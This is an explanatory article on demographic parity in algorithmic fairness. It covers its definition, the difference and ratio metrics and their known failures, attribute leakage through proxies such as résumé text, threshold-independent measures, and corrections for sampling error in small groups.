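# Demographic Parity: Its Definition, the Difference Metric and Its Known Failures

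## What demographic parity requires

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for decisions about people, such as whom to hire, admit or lend to. A decision procedure satisfies it when it selects the same share of every group, where groups are defined by a characteristic such as race or sex. Most current work on the criterion comes from machine learning, where researchers use it to check automated decisions, but the definition also applies to decisions made by people. The wider study of fairness predates this work. Psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2020), a catalogue of fairness definitions.

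*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives the example of a hypothetical firm with twelve applicants, five women and seven men. A screening program gives each applicant a *score*, S, between 0 and 1, and the firm hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, the *threshold*. The score and threshold together make up the *decision rule*, and the decision, Ŷ, is 1 for "hire" and 0 for "reject". The *protected attribute*, A, is the characteristic that defines the groups, in this case sex. Each applicant also has a *label*, Y, the outcome that the score tries to predict. Here the label records whether the firm actually hired the applicant, and the paper treats a positive label as a sign that the applicant is qualified.

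| Applicant | Score (S) | Decision (Ŷ) | Label (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Woman 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Woman 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Man 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Man 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Man 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Man 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Man 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Man 6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Man 7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The rule picks two of the five women and four of the seven men, so the *selection rates* are 40% and 57%. Three of the women and five of the men have positive labels, so the *base rates*, which don't depend on the rule, are 60% and 71%. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates regardless of the base rates, so this rule violates it.

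For a yes-or-no decision, the formal requirement is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) for all groups a and b.

Demographic parity requires that a member of group a have the same probability of selection as a member of group b. The firm must hire the same proportion of female and male applicants, but it need not hire as many women as men. The overall selection rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by group size, so if all the group rates are equal, they also equal the overall rate. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of a software package for measuring fairness, states the condition as each group's rate being equal to the overall rate. Equal selection rates also imply equal rejection rates, so the decision is statistically independent of A, and knowing an applicant's group does not change the probability that the rule selected that person.

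### From decisions to scores

A lender may raise its threshold when the economy weakens, and a firm with more vacancies may lower its threshold. Equal rates at one threshold are weak evidence of equal rates at another. In the hiring table, the gap between men and women changes erratically with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the firm would hire two men and no women. At 0.3, it would hire 60% of the women and 71% of the men. At 0.2, it would hire 80% of the women and still 71% of the men.

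The general form of demographic parity removes this dependence by applying to the score. It requires S to be independent of A, which means that scores have the same distribution in every group:

P(S ≥ z | A = a) = P(S ≥ z) for every group a and every value z.

The rule selects a person exactly when S ≥ t, so a group's selection rate is the share of its members who score t or more. If the groups' score distributions are identical, their selection rates are therefore equal at any common threshold. Conversely, if the rates are equal at every common threshold, the distributions are identical, because the shares at or above every possible threshold determine the whole distribution. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that the groups must share a threshold for identical distributions to guarantee parity. If scores in both groups are spread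 evenly from 0 to 1, for example, a threshold of 0.5 for one group and 0.7 for the other would select 50% and 30%.

Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, call independence of the score "strong demographic parity". They measure departures from it by averaging the gap in selection rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the hiring table, the average gap is 14 percentage points, compared with 17 at the threshold the firm chose. They also prove that, for two groups, this average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the score distributions, which is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. This distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

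Engineers often require only a much weaker condition, that the groups have equal average scores, because it is easier to build into training. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9, both groups average 0.5. But a threshold of 0.6 would select nobody from the first group and half of the second.

### Approximate parity and what it guarantees

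Exact equality is usually too strict a requirement. With five women and seven men, the firm could reach it only by hiring everyone or no one. Practical versions therefore allow some slack, written ε. One version lets selection rates differ by at most ε, and another requires the ratio of the lower rate to the higher to be at least 1 − ε. A third caps the mutual information between score and group, which measures how much one reveals about the other and is zero exactly when they are independent.

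Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave a definition with slack that covers any number of outcomes. One of their examples is a credit card company that uses data about a website's visitors to decide which card to advertise to each of them, so the outcome is one offer among several. They compare the groups' outcome distributions by their *total variation distance*:

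D = ½ × the sum, over all outcomes o, of |P(o | A = a) − P(o | A = b)|.

Suppose 50% of group a see the best offer, 30% a middling one and 20% a poor one, while the figures for group b are 40%, 30% and 30%. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 points, so D, half their sum, is 10 points. Demographic parity holds "up to bias ε" if D is at most ε. With two outcomes, the two differences are always the same size, so D is the gap in selection rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes the same simplification for yes-or-no variables in general.

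A small D limits how differently the two groups are treated. If D is at most ε, the probability of any set of outcomes differs by at most ε between the groups. In the example, 80% of group a and 70% of group b see an offer that is at least middling, and no other set of offers has a gap above 10 points.

Demographic parity also limits what an observer can infer about a person's group from their outcome. When parity is exact, the observer can infer nothing. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person with outcome o belongs to group a as P(o | A = a) × P(A = a) / P(o). Under exact parity, P(o | A = a) equals P(o), so the two cancel and leave P(A = a), the group's share of the population. If a group makes up 10% of the population, it makes up 10% of the people who receive each outcome.

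When parity is only approximate, outcomes reveal almost nothing about group membership on average, but a particular outcome can still reveal someone's group. If 1% of group a and nobody in group b sees a certain offer, D can be as low as 0.01, yet everyone who saw that offer belongs to group a. Dwork and colleagues formally state that, given any outcome, the probabilities of belonging to each group differ by at most ε. That fails for rare outcomes, and it also fails whenever the groups differ much in size. For the 10% minority above, the probabilities are 10% and 90% even under exact parity.

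A correct version of the guarantee uses the lowest *balanced error rate* that anyone can achieve when guessing group membership. A balanced error rate is the average of the error rates in the two groups. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) relates the minimum to total variation distance, D, by the formula (1 − D)/2. When D is zero, the minimum is 50%, the same as a coin toss. In the hiring table, D is 17 points. The best strategy there is to guess "man" for everyone hired and "woman" for everyone rejected, which has a balanced error rate of 41%.

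*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) applies the same reasoning one step earlier, to the data that go into the decision. It trains the decision rule against an "adversary", a second model that learns to guess A from those data. If the best adversary does no better than chance, no rule built on the data can have a gap in selection rates, because the decisions of a rule with a gap could be used to guess A better than chance.

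### Why deleting the protected attribute does not produce parity

By the argument above, removing sex or race from the data guarantees parity only if the remaining features carry no information about group membership, and they nearly always carry some.

A single feature can be enough to make selection rates unequal. If a firm selects applicants with five years' experience, and half of the men but only a third of the women have it, the selection rates are 50% and 33%, even though the firm never considers sex. In larger data sets, features can also combine into a near-copy of the missing attribute, which Dwork and colleagues call a *redundant encoding*. They cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting the field from his own profile would hardly have hidden it. *Classification* gives the example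 of a website whose visitors are only slightly more likely to be female. A browsing history contains many such weak correlations, and together they can identify sex quite accurately. A model trained without the attribute can then learn essentially the same function as one trained with it.

Résumés are the best-studied case. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) used 709,000 real applications to eight American IT firms. They matched men and women with similar skills, education and experience, then trained models to tell the men's résumés from the women's. They reported the results as an AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one sex above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple word-based model reached 0.85 on the full text. With names, gendered words and hobbies removed, it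 still reached 0.75, and a more sophisticated language model reached 0.82.

Parasurama and Sedoc could lower the sex classifier's score to about 0.7 before their screening model became worse at predicting which applicants got a callback. Even the 0.7 may overstate how well the method works, because they did not retrain the classifier after each round of deletions, and a retrained one might have picked up other clues.

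Text written by AI can carry similar traces. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues had language models write German résumés from 30 real but anonymous profiles, pairing each with 40 different names. They removed the names and neutralised gendered word forms. A simple classifier still recovered the sex of the original name, with an AUC of 0.90 for ChatGPT's résumés and 0.915 for Gemini's. Much of the signal came from the choice between near-synonyms. The models used *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, more often when the name was a woman's. The difference between German and Turkish names left almost no trace, so leakage depends on the attribute as well as the text.

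Leininger and her co-authors stress that being able to recover an attribute does not prove that decisions depend on it. Two other experiments test decisions more directly. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 invented résumés for jobs in Singapore and varied only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end. The language models they tested could identify ethnicity and gender from these details with high accuracy. The models also tended to favour résumés with markers of Chinese and white men over others with identical qualifications. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical markers, so the result shows how models respond to such clues but not how often real résumés contain them.

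*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) used membership of a college's alumni network as the clue to race, comparing two historically Black institutions with two predominantly white ones. A college's name also signals prestige and region, but suppressing the model's internal representation of race reduced the resulting bias, which suggests that race explained at least part of it.

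Deleting the protected attribute guarantees only that people whose remaining features are identical get the same decision. Mitchell and colleagues classify this as a special case of *conditional demographic parity*, which requires groups to have equal selection rates among people who share a stated characteristic, such as education or the department they applied to.

### Criteria that use the label

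The main alternatives to demographic parity all depend on Y. *Equalized odds* requires groups to have equal true positive rates (the share of qualified people whom the rule selects) and equal false positive rates (the share of unqualified people whom it selects). *Equal opportunity* requires only equal true positive rates. In the hiring table, the false positive rate is 50% for both sexes, but the rule selects 60% of the qualified men and 33% of the qualified women, so it fails both criteria. *Calibration* within groups requires every score to match the share of people in each group with that score who have a positive label. For example, 80% of the people in each group who score 0.8 should have a positive label.

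Demographic parity does not depend on the label, so erasing the last column of the table would leave the selection rates at 40% and 57%. This is an advantage where labels are missing or untrustworthy. Criminal justice data sets, for example, often record re-arrest in place of re-offending, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that re-arrest partly reflects whom the police choose to arrest. The drawback is that a rule can satisfy demographic parity while selecting the wrong people, which is why Dwork and her co-authors judged demographic parity inadequate as a definition of fairness.

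Neither demographic parity nor equalized odds implies the other, although Fairlearn describes equalized odds as "stricter". A rule that hired all the qualified applicants in the table and no others would satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity, because it would hire 60% of the women and 71% of the men.

### Other names for the criterion

Demographic parity has several names in the literature. The most common is *statistical parity*, which Dwork and her co-authors use. The textbook's term is *independence*, which covers scores as well as decisions. Makhlouf and colleagues also list "equal acceptance rate", "benchmarking" and "group fairness", though many writers use "group fairness" for all criteria that compare groups, including equalized odds.

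Some technical papers also call the criterion "disparate impact", but that name is best avoided because it refers to a doctrine of American discrimination law. The doctrine concerns practices that fall disproportionately hard on a protected group, unlike *disparate treatment*, where the decision-maker uses the protected attribute itself. Unequal selection rates can serve as initial evidence of disparate impact, but according to Fairlearn, the evidence must still show a causal link between the practice and the alleged discrimination, and the court examines the particulars. A rule can therefore violate demographic parity and still be lawful.

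## How the difference metric is calculated and what it leaves out

The usual measure of how far a decision rule departs from demographic parity is the *demographic parity difference*. Fairlearn defines it as the largest group selection rate minus the smallest:

demographic parity difference = highest selection rate − lowest selection rate.

The main alternative uses division. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, and software usually reports the lowest one:

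lowest impact ratio = lowest selection rate / highest selection rate.

When all groups have equal rates, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1.

Fairlearn illustrates the calculation and what it leaves out with an example of 18 people in three groups. The calculation uses only each person's group and the decision about them. Each group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the size of the group.

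| Group | Members | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 3 | 75% | 1.00 |
| b | 6 | 3 | 50% | 0.67 |
| c | 8 | 4 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Everyone | 18 | 10 | 56% | |

The highest selection rate is 75% and the lowest is 50%, so the difference is 0.25 and the ratio of the lowest to the highest is 0.67. Group c has the most people selected because it is the largest group, but its selection rate is tied for the lowest.

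### What a single number cannot show

A difference of 0.25 does not show which group has the lower rate. It also depends only on the highest and lowest rates, however many groups there are. In the example, one group has a higher rate than the other two, which suggests that the rule favours that group. If the rates were 75%, 75% and 50%, the difference would still be 0.25, but the pattern would suggest that the rule disadvantages the third group.

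The difference also leaves out group sizes. If the rule had rejected one more of group a's four members, all three rates would be 50% and the difference would be 0. If group a had 4,000 members, reaching 50% would take 1,000 more rejections. The difference is 0.25 for both group sizes, although sampling error could easily explain the gap in the smaller group.

The difference metric, like the criterion, is calculated without using the labels, even though Fairlearn's function requires them as an input. In the 18-person example, the rule selected both unqualified members of group a and rejected the only unqualified member of group b, so the false positive rates differ by 1.0, the largest possible gap.

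The simplest remedy is to publish the selection rates and group sizes along with the difference. Fairlearn's MetricFrame tool keeps the rate for every group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) discusses another option, from Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies each group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. This makes the measure less sensitive to noise in tiny groups, but it also understates real harm to them. Even if a rule selected no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population, that group's weighted gap could not exceed 0.01.

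### Signed gaps and other points of comparison

Some tools preserve the direction of the gap. AIF360, an IBM toolkit that Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) introduced in *AI Fairness 360*, subtracts the selection rate of the "privileged" group from that of the "unprivileged" group, so a negative value means that the unprivileged group has the lower rate. Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020), in *AI Fairness*, apply it to American census data in which the favourable label is an income above $50,000. They find a gap of −0.105 between non-white and white people, which shrinks to −0.051 after they transform the data. Both figures are gaps in base rates, because the example has no decision rule yet. AIF360 uses the name "statistical parity difference" for gaps in both labels and decisions, so a reader has to check which one a figure describes.

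The sign itself is not standardised. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) subtracts in the opposite order, so there a positive value means that the protected group is behind. IBM's *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric*, which documents one of the company's products, also treats a negative value as an advantage for the group being monitored. A score of −0.105 would therefore have opposite meanings in two tools from the same company. (The product page also gives the metric's range as 0 to 1, then explains what values below 0 mean.)

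The sign of the difference is useful when only one direction would count as harm. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), the auditor names the adverse direction in advance and then checks whether the gap in that direction exceeds an allowed amount. The adverse direction depends on the outcome being predicted. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) divides one designated group's rate by another's, so the ratio can be above 1. A low ratio is bad for the group in the numerator if the model predicts who will pass the bar exam, but a high ratio is bad for that group if the model predicts who will default on a loan.

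With three or more groups, a signed gap needs a reference point. Fairlearn can compare each group with the overall selection rate and report the largest gap. In the 18-person example, group a is 19 percentage points above the overall rate and the other groups are 6 below it, so the result is 0.19 instead of 0.25. Oracle's *Fairness Metrics* describes a similar default that compares each group with the rest of the sample.

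The overall rate always lies between the highest and lowest group rates, so the largest gap between a group's rate and the overall rate is at least half the demographic parity difference and at most all of it. Where it falls in that range depends on group sizes. Suppose a rule selects 50% of one group and 30% of another. If the groups are equally large, the overall rate is 40% and the largest gap is 10 points. If the second group is a tenth of the population, the overall rate is 48% and the largest gap is 18 points. The demographic parity difference is 20 points in both cases, which makes it easier to compare across populations.

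### Difference or ratio

The difference and the ratio can rank the same two rules in opposite orders.

| Selection rates | Difference | Impact ratio | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 90% and 75% | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The gap in the second row is 15 times as large as the gap in the first. But members of one group are twice as likely to be selected as members of the other in the first row, and only 1.2 times as likely in the second.

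Mahoney and her co-authors wrote that the two versions "essentially convey the same information". That is true only when parity is exact. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, prove how they relate otherwise:

1 − ratio = difference / highest rate.

The highest rate is at most 1, so 1 − ratio is always at least as large as the difference. A rule with a ratio of at least 0.9 therefore has a difference of at most 0.1. The reverse does not hold, since rates of 1% and 0% give a difference of only 0.01 but a ratio of 0.

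The difference limits the ratio more tightly when the rates are known to lie in a narrow range well above zero. If all rates are between a and b, a difference of d means that 1 − ratio is between d/b and d/(a + d). For rates between 40% and 70%, a difference of 0.1 implies a ratio between 0.80 and 0.86. For rates between 1% and 41%, the same difference allows any ratio from 0.09 to 0.76. Yeh and her co-authors limit their proof to two groups, but the first formula works for any number of groups because it uses only the highest and lowest rates. In Fairlearn's example, the ratio is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33, which is 1 − 0.67.

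Yeh and colleagues also drew 1.5 million random models for each of several settings, using data on criminal recidivism and on political lies. They measured gaps in error rates and accuracy rather than selection rates, though the formula is the same. When they left the protected attribute out of the inputs, the differences in error rates were mostly small, but the ratios still ranged from 0 to 1, so a small difference may be easy to achieve without any effort to be fair. They recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference, and consider reporting both better still. Few researchers seem to have chosen between the two deliberately. Yeh and her colleagues spoke to the teams behind five papers that used one of the two measures in training, and all five teams had chosen the difference because earlier work used it.

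The case for the ratio is weaker than this suggests, because the ratio depends on whether it compares selection rates or rejection rates. As the last column of the table shows, a rule that selects 90% of one group and 75% of the other rejects 10% and 25%, so members of the second group are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The difference is 0.15 either way. It also converts directly to numbers of people. With 10,000 applicants in each group, a difference of 0.15 represents 1,500 people and a difference of 0.01 represents 100. Publishing the rates avoids the need to choose between the two measures, since anyone can then calculate both.

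A report should at least name its measure, because libraries calculate demographic parity differently. PyTorch-Ignite's *DemographicParityDifference* returns the largest gap between any two groups, while Lightning AI's *Group Fairness* documents a "demographic parity" function that returns a ratio. A score of 0.9 is terrible as a difference but fairly good as a ratio.

### The 0.1 cut-off

Researchers often treat a difference below 0.1 as acceptable. Narla, who applies this cut-off across eight evaluations, calls it a "research convention" rather than a binding legal standard. The definition of demographic parity does not include this cut-off. According to *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026), the acceptable gap depends on the application and on policy.

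A fixed cut-off is more lenient when selection is rare. With a cut-off of 0.1, a firm that hires 8% of its male applicants and none of its female applicants passes, because the difference is 0.08. No selection rule can fail this test if its highest group selection rate is below 10%.

By the formula from Yeh and her co-authors, a ratio of 0.8, the familiar cut-off from American employment guidelines, corresponds to a difference of one-fifth of the highest rate. It therefore matches the 0.1 cut-off for the difference only when the highest rate is 50%. The ratio is the stricter test when the highest rate is below 50%, and the difference is stricter when it is above.

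### Gaps that change with the threshold

When decisions are made by applying a threshold to a score, the difference describes only that threshold. The earlier hiring table showed how much the gap can change with the threshold. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Retiring ΔDP*, their notation for the demographic parity difference, that researchers should replace the metric for this reason. They criticise both the gap in selection rates at one threshold and the gap in average scores, which many researchers report instead.

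Two groups can have the same average score but different selection rates. In one example, group a has five members, four of whom score 0.4 and one 0.9, while group b has six members who all score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold that selects scores of at least 0.5 selects 20% of group a and all of group b.

The other example has two people in each group. Those in group a score 0.35 and 0.55, and those in group b score 0.45 and 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 selects one person from each group, so the difference is 0. A threshold of 0.6 selects nobody from group a and one person from group b, so the difference is 0.5. (The paper prints 0.67, which must be a slip, since a group of two can only have a selection rate of 0%, 50% or 100%.)

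Han and his co-authors propose two replacements that compare whole score distributions. The simpler one is the *area between cumulative curves*, or ABCC. The cumulative curve F shows, for each value x, the share of a group that scores x or less:

ABCC = the integral from 0 to 1 of |F_a(x) − F_b(x)| dx.

The distance between the curves at x is the gap in selection rates when the threshold is just above x. ABCC is therefore the average of that gap over all thresholds, a measure Jiang and colleagues had already used.

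In the example with equal averages, the gap is 0.8 for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5, and 0.2 for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9. Each range has an area of 0.08, so ABCC is 0.16. Group b has the higher selection rate in the first range and group a in the second, so the differences cancel out in the average scores. In the example with two people per group, the gap is 0.5 over two ranges of length 0.1, so ABCC is 0.10.

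The other replacement is the *area between density curves*, or ABPC. A density curve f is high where a group has many scores and low where it has few:

ABPC = the integral from 0 to 1 of |f_a(x) − f_b(x)| dx.

ABPC runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 2, when they do not overlap. It is twice the total variation distance defined earlier, so the gap in selection rates at any threshold is at most half of ABPC. Unlike ABCC, ABPC requires smoothing the sampled scores into a curve, and the result depends on the amount of smoothing.

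ABPC measures how little the distributions overlap, but not how far apart they are. If one group's scores all lie very close to 0.50 and the other's very close to 0.51, ABPC is near its maximum of 2 while ABCC is only about 0.01. The problem with ABCC is that it depends on how spread out the scores are. Moving every score and the threshold halfway towards 0.5 would halve ABCC without changing any decision. A model can therefore look fairer on ABCC just by giving less extreme scores.

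Han and colleagues re-tested existing methods with these measures. The results below come from models that predict income from census data, with race as the protected attribute. During training, one method penalizes the gap in average scores. The other is the adversarial training described earlier, except that the adversary receives the model's output instead of its input.

| Training method | Accuracy | Selection-rate difference | Gap in average scores | ABCC | ABPC |
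|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5% | 0.193 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.647 |
| Penalty on average gap | 85.3% | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.108 | 0.622 |
| Adversarial | 80.0% | 0.039 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.213 |

The penalty removed 96% of the gap in average scores but only 46% of ABCC and 4% of ABPC. This is strong evidence against relying on average scores, especially for a model trained to equalise them. It is much weaker evidence against using the difference in selection rates, which stayed at 0.142 and so revealed the problem. Average scores are not always misleading, however. On a larger census data set, with sex as the protected attribute, the same penalty reduced both the average gap and ABCC from 0.080 to 0.016.

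The two replacements can also give conflicting results. Adversarial training on the smaller data set, with sex as the protected attribute, gave an ABCC of 0.006 but an ABPC of 0.88, and ABPC varied widely between runs. This is likely because the model's scores had bunched together, so tiny shifts between the groups left little overlap between their score distributions.

The simple metric is enough when the threshold is fixed. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a difference of zero makes decisions at that threshold independent of group membership. If an organisation never changes its pass mark and uses the score for nothing else, ABCC would mostly measure gaps at thresholds that affect no one. In the two-person example, a permanent threshold of 0.5 gives exact parity in decisions, and the ABCC of 0.10 has no practical consequence.

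A distribution-level measure makes more sense when the threshold moves, as in college admissions. It also suits cases where the score itself affects people, for instance by setting an interest rate, or where the prediction is a quantity with no threshold. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) handles numerical predictions by capping the Wasserstein distance between the groups' distributions. ABCC gives every threshold from 0 to 1 equal weight, so when the threshold moves only a little, the most informative figure may be the largest gap within the range the organisation might use.

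Even with a fixed threshold, the gap is sensitive to small changes when many people score near the threshold. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) points out that small errors in estimated scores can change decisions there, which makes the gap harder to estimate reliably. In the example with equal averages, everyone in group b scores exactly 0.5, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.51 would turn the group's 80-point lead into a 20-point deficit.

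### Several outcomes and many groups

Many decisions have more than two possible outcomes, such as credit tiers or levels of medical urgency. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, measure demographic parity in such cases by the worst gap for any outcome k and any pair of groups a and b:

worst gap = the maximum, over all k, a and b, of |P(Ŷ = k | A = a) − P(Ŷ = k | A = b)|.

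With two outcomes, this metric is the ordinary demographic parity difference. Each combination of attributes, such as female international students, counts as a separate group.

When there are more than two outcomes, a common shortcut is to choose one and merge all the others into "the rest". One test of this shortcut used census data sorted into three classes by income and education. The gap between men and women in predictions was only 0.049 for the class with low income and low education, but it was 0.323 for low income and high education and 0.274 for high income. An auditor who checked only the first class would have missed most of the disparity.

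The shortcut is misleading here only if the auditor stops after one outcome. Checking all three and keeping the largest gap also gives 0.323, because the new measure is calculated the same way. This measure gives all outcomes equal weight. If only high income matters, the relevant figure is 0.274.

With four or more outcomes, the worst gap can understate how differently a rule treats two groups. Suppose a bank has four credit card offers, and group a is 10 points more likely than group b to see each of the two best offers and 10 points less likely to see each of the other two. The worst gap is 10 points. The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute gaps, is 20 points, which is how much more likely group a is to see one of the two best offers. With three outcomes and two groups, the two measures always agree, because the signed gaps sum to zero and so the largest gap is the same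 size as the other two combined.

When there are many groups, an analyst must choose between reporting the worst gap and reporting an average. Han and colleagues extend ABCC and ABPC to several groups by averaging over all pairs, which can hide a single disadvantaged group. If nine of ten groups have identical scores and the tenth has an ABCC of 0.30 with each of them, only 9 of the 45 pairs have any gap, and the average is 0.06.

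Taking the maximum avoids this but makes the result depend on how finely the auditor divides the population. A group's selection rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so at least one subgroup has a rate as high as the group's and at least one has a rate as low. Splitting groups can therefore raise the demographic parity difference but never reduce it. An audit of twenty groups tends to report a larger difference than an audit of two for the same decisions about the same people.

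## Sampling error when groups are small or many

Sampling error also makes the measured demographic parity difference larger when there are more groups. An audit measures selection rates on a limited number of people, so the measured rates vary by chance around the *true rates*, the rates the rule would show on an unlimited number of similar people. Chance tends to raise the highest measured rate and lower the lowest, so the measured difference is too large on average.

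Suppose a rule has a true selection rate of 30% in every group, and each group has 50 members. The rule satisfies demographic parity exactly, but the measured rates still differ. The typical size of their chance variation is the *standard error*:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true rate and n is the group's size. Here it is √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or 0.065. The expected gap between the highest and lowest rates is roughly the standard error times a constant, d₂, which JMP (2026), a maker of statistical software, defines as the expected range of independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 1. The values below come from Oregon State University's *Publications and Resources on Statistical Process Control (SPC)*.

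| Number of groups | d₂ | Expected difference, 50 people per group | Expected difference, 500 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.128 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2.326 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 3.078 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

With ten groups of 50, the highest selection rate would typically be about 40% and the lowest about 20%. The rule would therefore nearly always fail the 0.1 cut-off, with an impact ratio of around 0.5, even though it gives every group the same chance of selection.

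The bias is largest when the true rates are equal. If two groups of 50 instead have true rates of 20% and 50%, chance will almost never reverse their order, so the measured difference averages almost exactly 0.30. Sampling error matters only for conclusions about how the rule behaves in general. If a firm has data on all of last year's applicants and wants to know what happened to them, the measured difference is exact.

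### Correcting a summary metric for chance

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that six ways of summarising differences between groups all exaggerate disparities. Three depend on extreme values: the highest rate minus the lowest, the highest divided by the lowest, and the largest distance of any group from the mean. The other three use every group: the average distance from the mean, the variance, and the generalized entropy index, which economists use to measure inequality.

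For some of the metrics, the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least the absolute value of the average. Suppose two groups have equal true rates, and chance puts the first group 10 points ahead in half of all samples and 10 points behind in the other half. The signed gaps average zero, but the absolute gaps average 10 points. The inequality also applies to the highest rate minus the lowest, a metric that Lum and colleagues tested by simulation.

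In the simulations, which divided about 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, the bias grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. An auditor who compared disparities among 15 age groups with those among 40 language groups could therefore conclude that language was the bigger problem even if the true disparities were the same.

The variance is the easiest metric to correct because its bias has an exact formula:

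expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. In the example with true rates of 30%, the true variance is zero, but the measured variance averages 0.0042, which is the squared standard error.

This correction is not enough for a confidence interval from an ordinary *bootstrap*. A bootstrap draws people at random from each group, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. It recalculates the metric, repeats the process many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The original rates already contain chance variation and resampling adds more, but the correction subtracts only one of the two.

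The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both. For each group, it replaces the squared standard error with

2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²,

using the resampled rate for p. For a rate of 30% and a group of 50, this is 0.0083, almost twice the single correction. Lum and colleagues tested all three versions on 100 simulated groups. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

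| True rates and group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal rates, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal rates, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal rates, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The new estimator applies only to the variance, but the bootstrap has a similar problem with the demographic parity difference. With ten groups, nearly every resample has some gap between the highest and lowest selection rates, so the confidence interval lies above zero even when the true rates are equal.

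Lum and colleagues also trained a model on the Adult data set, which contains American census records from 1994, to predict who earned more than $50,000. Some groups were tiny, such as people over 85, who made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities in true positive rates by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. True positive rates use only the people with positive labels, so they are noisier than selection rates. The result doesn't show that a gap in selection rates was due to sampling error, and an interval that includes zero doesn't show that the true positive rates were equal.

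### Testing a gap between two groups

The standard test for a gap between two selection rates is the *two-proportion z-test*:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the measured rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the rate for both groups combined. If the true rates are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. Analysts conventionally call a gap *statistically significant* when z is outside that range.

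| Selected | Difference | Impact ratio | z (absolute value) | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 and 2 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.21 to 0.41 |
| 2,250 of 5,000 and 2,500 of 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

The first gap looks worse than the second on both the difference and the ratio, but it is not evidence of a real disparity. When a rule selects three people from two groups of ten, a split of one and two is as even as possible. If the true rates were equal, a gap as large as the second would occur in fewer than one in a million samples.

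A gap can be statistically significant without being important. With a million people in each group, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be significant at selection rates near 50%. A confidence interval is more useful than a significance test because it shows both the size of the gap and the uncertainty about it.

A large disparity can also go undetected when a group is small. The probability that a test detects a real gap is its *power*, and analysts usually aim for 80%. By the standard formula, detecting a gap between rates of 30% and 40% with 80% power requires about 350 people in each group, and a gap between 30% and 35% requires about 1,400. Real subgroups are often much smaller. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, the median subgroup had 308 patients. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the term "resolution limit" for the point where statistical uncertainty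 exceeds the disparity being measured.

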